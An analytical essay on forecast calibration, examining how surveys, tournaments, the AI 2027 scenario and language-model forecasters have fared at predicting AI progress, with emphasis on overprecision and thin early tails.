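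Forecasters in geopolitical tournaments come much closer to calibration. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of one tournament, in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of events. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points, and by about one point among those who had received training and worked in teams. The tournament forecasters had two advantages over the executives. The organisers defined the possible outcomes, so forecasters judged probabilities instead of producing ranges, and answers arrived often enough to learn from. The remaining overconfidence was worst in the most confident forecasts, which leave the least probability for the tails.

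Online crowds are also well calibrated on average. In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the forecasts were made hours to years ahead, and that events happened at about the rate the crowds had predicted.

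That average conceals errors in particular fields. Blizovsky (2026), writing for the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that the crowds overstated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and understated them in elections. Errors like these can cancel out. If a crowd gives 10% to two equal-sized groups of events, and one group happens 5% of the time and the other 15%, its combined record looks perfectly calibrated.

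Forecasters have generally expected technology events too early, but most AI forecasters have lately made the opposite error. An analyst who learned a correction from technology questions in general would therefore have lowered the early tail for AI when it needed raising. The general pattern may arise because many technology questions are about whether a company will do something by a deadline, and companies are often late.

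A low average error is weak evidence that small probabilities are accurate. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reports on 1,141 markets that the company Hypermind has run since 2014. When forecasts were grouped into five-point bands of probability, predicted and actual frequencies differed by less than one percentage point on average. An error of 0.9 points matters little for an event with a 50% chance, but it could mean forecasting 1% for an event with a 0.1% chance.

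### A year of AI forecasts

Forecasters can get a median badly wrong and still have honest tails, as long as their ranges are wide enough to include the outcome. Most scorecards for AI forecasts include only medians.

In a survey that opened in late 2024, the website AI Digest collected 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The respondents were unusually bullish, since half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the survey, published the results. The last column below divides the actual change by the change the median respondent expected, so a figure above 100% means the median forecast was too low.

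| Quantity | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
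| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but the FrontierMath result makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% while the survey was open, and people who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that o3 beat the earlier respondents' median for the end of 2025 before 2024 was over, which was only a few weeks after they answered.

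Revenue was the largest miss, partly because the starting figure was outdated. The $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the December total. Tripling that total would have given only $19.2 billion, so a forecast that treated tripling as the fast case would have missed even with the correct starting figure. A respondent with a median of $16 billion needed an upper limit of almost twice that for their range to contain the outcome.

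Respondents also gave the chances that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. The median was 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. If the three events were unrelated and the probabilities were right, all three would happen 12% of the time, so this result is only mildly disappointing.

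People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. This makes it hard to choose between AGI timelines by checking whose forecasts for last year were right. Two forecasters can predict the same test scores for next year but expect HLMI decades apart, because they disagree about how much those scores matter.

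### Probabilities for what actually happened

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides better evidence about tails, because participants gave whole distributions in 2022 and some questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of these questions in 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors.

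The institute also calculated the probabilities each group had given to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks by mid-2025 and at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
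| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were unrelated, calibrated superforecasters would see all of them about once in 32,000 tournaments, and calibrated experts about once in 500. But language models improved faster than expected, and this contributed to all four. In the extreme case where a single unknown determines all four outcomes, the chance that they all happen equals the smallest of their probabilities, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The superforecasters' early tails still look too thin, but the evidence against them is closer to one unlikely event than to four. On this reading, the experts' record gives little cause for concern.

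### Early results from LEAP

LEAP is too new for many of its questions to have resolved, but some of its median forecasts already look slow. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

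The experts' median implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. That April, the AI Futures Project had estimated a doubling time of four to four and a half months. At a four-month doubling time, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to 6.4 hours by the end of December. The panel's median expert also put the 50% date for eight-hour tasks at 2030, and the median superforecaster put it at 2028. If the horizon doubled every four months from METR's May figure, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026. None of this yet puts the outcome outside anyone's range, and a panelist with a 90% range of 2 to 10 hours could turn out to have been sensible.

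A panel can be well calibrated as a whole even if its members are overprecise, and this panel's answers suggest how often their individual ranges should miss the truth. Murphy and colleagues report that uncertainty within each expert's forecast and disagreement between experts each account for about half of the total variation. Suppose the panel as a whole is calibrated, the distributions are bell curves, and each expert's variance and the variance between their means are both 1. The truth then has a variance of 2 around the panel's average, and the typical expert's error has a variance of 3. An expert's 90% range extends 1.645 units to each side, which is only 0.95 standard deviations of that error, so it contains the truth 66% of the time.

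Few AI forecasters publish how often outcomes fall inside their own ranges, but Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, has done so. When Todd checked five outcomes in October 2026, three were inside the intervals. In the other two, AI had progressed faster than Todd expected. Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% by the end of 2025.

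Three hits out of five is fewer than expected for 90% ranges, though a calibrated forecaster would do that badly 8% of the time. LEAP usually collects quartiles, and if Todd's intervals were the middle 50%, three hits would be slightly more than expected. Some of the five forecasts concern the end of 2026 or later, so the count could still change.

Todd's explanation of the errors is more useful than the count. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI would continue the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older, slower one, and Todd often forecast a point halfway between. Suppose the slow trend leads to a benchmark score of 20% and the fast one to 80%. A forecaster who can't tell which will continue should give a range that covers both. A forecast of 50%, with a range of 40% to 60%, will miss in either case. Todd also thought of benchmark scores in percentage points, although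 at the low end a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A range set in percentage points around a score of 2% will leave far too little room above it.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had forecast the slowest progress, followed by AI experts. The superforecasters were optimistic about revenue but still underestimated it. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

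### *AI 2027* compared with events

The best-known forecast in the opposite direction is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario. Its authors graded each measurable prediction by dividing the actual pace of progress by the pace in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) concluded in February that events had moved at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Later data raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

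The single figure combines very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Todd notes that for September 2026 the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

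The grade also depends on how the authors average. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve that the authors mistakenly drew on their graph.

By November, AI progress had moved ahead of *AI 2027* on one measure. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. A planner who had concluded in February that progress was slower than the scenario would have had to revise their plans within nine months.

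These grades can't show whether the authors' tail probabilities were honest, because a scenario describes only one path, but the authors' forecast ranges can. In August 2026, the 80% ranges for the arrival of the automated coder were January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2027 to January 2050 for Halstead, and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. All three assume that developers go as fast as they technically can. An arrival before January 2027 could prove all three ranges wrong, but nobody could show that Lifland's range was too early until October 2070.

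### The mathematics that arrived 28 years early

The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, around 2054, 30 years later. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

A median that far off is embarrassing, but how much probability the forecasters gave to an arrival that early matters more. The median alone doesn't determine that probability, so estimating it requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. The survey's 2023 answers about HLMI provide two options. For the median respondent given the fixed-probabilities wording, the wait for a 10% chance was a quarter of the wait for a 50% chance. In the pooled forecast, it was a sixth. The table applies both ratios to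 a 30-year median.

| Curve | Chance within 21 months if the 10% wait is a quarter of the median | If it is a sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Log-logistic | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Weibull | 1.4% | 3.4% |

The implied probability of the event happening so early is between one in 250 and one in 30. For researchers to have given it a 10% chance, the wait until their 10% date would have had to be one-seventeenth of the wait until their median date, which would be a very unusual spread for this survey.

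Other forecasters gave direct answers to similar questions. Alexander reports the first figure in this table, and Todd's own estimate is the second.

| Forecasters | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | End of 2026 | 5% |
| Todd | December 2027 | 7% |
| LEAP's median expert | End of 2027 | 10% |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | Before 2030 | 26.5% |

LEAP's question covers substantial help from AI, while Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof after peer review. The small Metaculus crowd also expected a much longer wait than there turned out to be, with a median of December 2035. But despite the stricter conditions, it had by far the fattest early tail.

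An event in the tail counts more heavily against a forecast that gave it a lower probability. If people are as overprecise as in the laboratory, events they give a 1% chance happen about 17% of the time, which is 17 times as often as they would if people were calibrated. For LEAP's 10%, the ratio is only about three. The researchers' forecast is therefore fairly strong evidence that the early tail was too thin, while LEAP's provides little.

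People talk about this milestone because it came early, so even the ratio of 17 is too high. The 2023 edition of the survey covered 39 specific tasks. If each had an independent 1% chance of being achieved surprisingly early, there would be a 32% chance that at least one was.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates another, subtler bias with data from Metaculus. Questions about whether something will happen by a distant date can resolve early only if it happens. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of arriving in the first two years of a 20-year period, and ten do. Someone who scores only the resolved questions finds that all ten outcomes fell in the forecaster's 10% tail, and wrongly concludes that the forecaster is badly calibrated. The other 90 milestones are left out of the score because their questions are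 still open.

The bias is visible even when such questions are rare. In a sample of 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus events, only 35 events had resolved before a scheduled date that was still in the future, but including them visibly changed the platform's calibration curve. Nearly all long-range AI milestones are of this kind.

Organisers can avoid the bias by scoring every milestone on the same date. For the AI Impacts survey, they would add up the probabilities respondents gave to each task happening by late 2026 and compare the total with the number that had happened. If the probabilities add up to eight, 16 completed tasks would mean the early tails were too thin, while nine would mean the mathematics forecast was an unlucky exception.

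### How many surprises there have been

When recent forecasts of AI capabilities were wrong, they usually predicted slower progress than occurred, but the scorecards overstate how many of these errors are independent. If the errors of n forecasts have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 forecasts are as informative as 1.9 independent ones, and adding questions with the same correlation can't raise this above two. A decade of forecasts that includes a slowdown would be more informative than forecasts on another hundred benchmarks from 2026.

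Some forecasts were too high. AI Digest's respondents expected public concern about technology to more than quadruple, but it rose by about 40%. They also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, as did *AI 2027*. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment yet, so AI's abilities and revenue have surprised forecasters, but its effect on the whole economy has not.

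Company leaders have a worse record with dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which five had come due by September. Only the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 came true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and a prediction with a date but no probability can't be assessed for calibration.

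Todd is more charitable to the leaders and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. That turns a single date into a range, and it means the leaders erred by predicting too early, while everyone else predicted too late. An organiser who responded to the past 18 months by moving every forecast earlier would make the leaders' forecasts worse. The evidence better supports widening ranges in both directions, and widening them more on the early side for forecasters who have predicted too late.

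### Language models as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the usual design, in which a program guides a leading model through lengthy research before the model gives a probability. One company founder told Alexander that such a system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months.

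Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. In regular contests on Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 they trailed by 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

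Part of this success may come from copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the models can see the current price. *The copier line* examines 423,396 resolved forecasts on such questions from 527 entries. After correcting for multiple comparisons, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. One model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. A model can equal a superforecaster by slightly adjusting a good market price, but there is no good market price for AGI in 2045.

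Language models give ranges that are too narrow. Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models for 99% ranges around quantities that could be estimated from general knowledge. On average, the ranges contained the truth 65% of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges should have been about 2.8 times as wide, close to the 2.7 times that Alpert and Raiffa's students needed for their 98% ranges before feedback. The researchers brought the hit rate up to 99% by widening the ranges according to past errors. Newer models may need less correction. The psychologist Don Moore has since given people and language models the same task to compare their overprecision. Researchers could predict the result in *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, on the Social Science Prediction Platform, until the end of November 2026.

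The contests in which AI has caught up provide almost no information about rare or distant events. The first batch of *ForecastGym* (2026), a new benchmark for AI forecasters, had 150 questions covering two weeks. Of these, 109 concerned sports and culture, because more than nine in ten of the available market questions are about sport. Of the 144 questions that have settled, 46.5% resolved "yes". Even if a tenth of the settled questions had concerned events with a 1% chance, there would be an 87% chance that none of those events happened. A bot that always answered 0.1% to such questions would probably have scored better than one that correctly answered 1%.

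AI forecasters also underestimate AI, as people do. A few months before the Navier–Stokes result, they were among the forecasters who gave a 5% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved in 2026. Alexander reports that they were weaker on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and experts believe that top superforecasters still do better. Weakness on conditional questions matters because nearly every AGI forecast assumes something, such as no war or no deliberate pause. Asking many models would not solve the problem, since models that learned from much the same text are likely to make the same mistakes. On Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

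The main advantage of bots for measuring tail probabilities is that they don't get tired. An organiser who needs 630 unrelated questions to distinguish a 1% probability from a 0.1% one can't expect a person to research them all carefully. A bot could do it in a day, although the questions would take just as long to resolve.

Games may let researchers test forecasts without waiting for real events. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, an open version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can reload a saved position and play it again. They plan to use it for conditional and causal questions, but it would suit tail probabilities just as well. A researcher could replay one position 1,000 times, count how often a small nation conquers the map, and compare that frequency with the forecaster's estimate of, say, 1%. Passing this test would show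 that a model can judge rare events in a world whose rules it knows, but that skill may not carry over to AGI, where forecasters disagree mostly about what the rules are.
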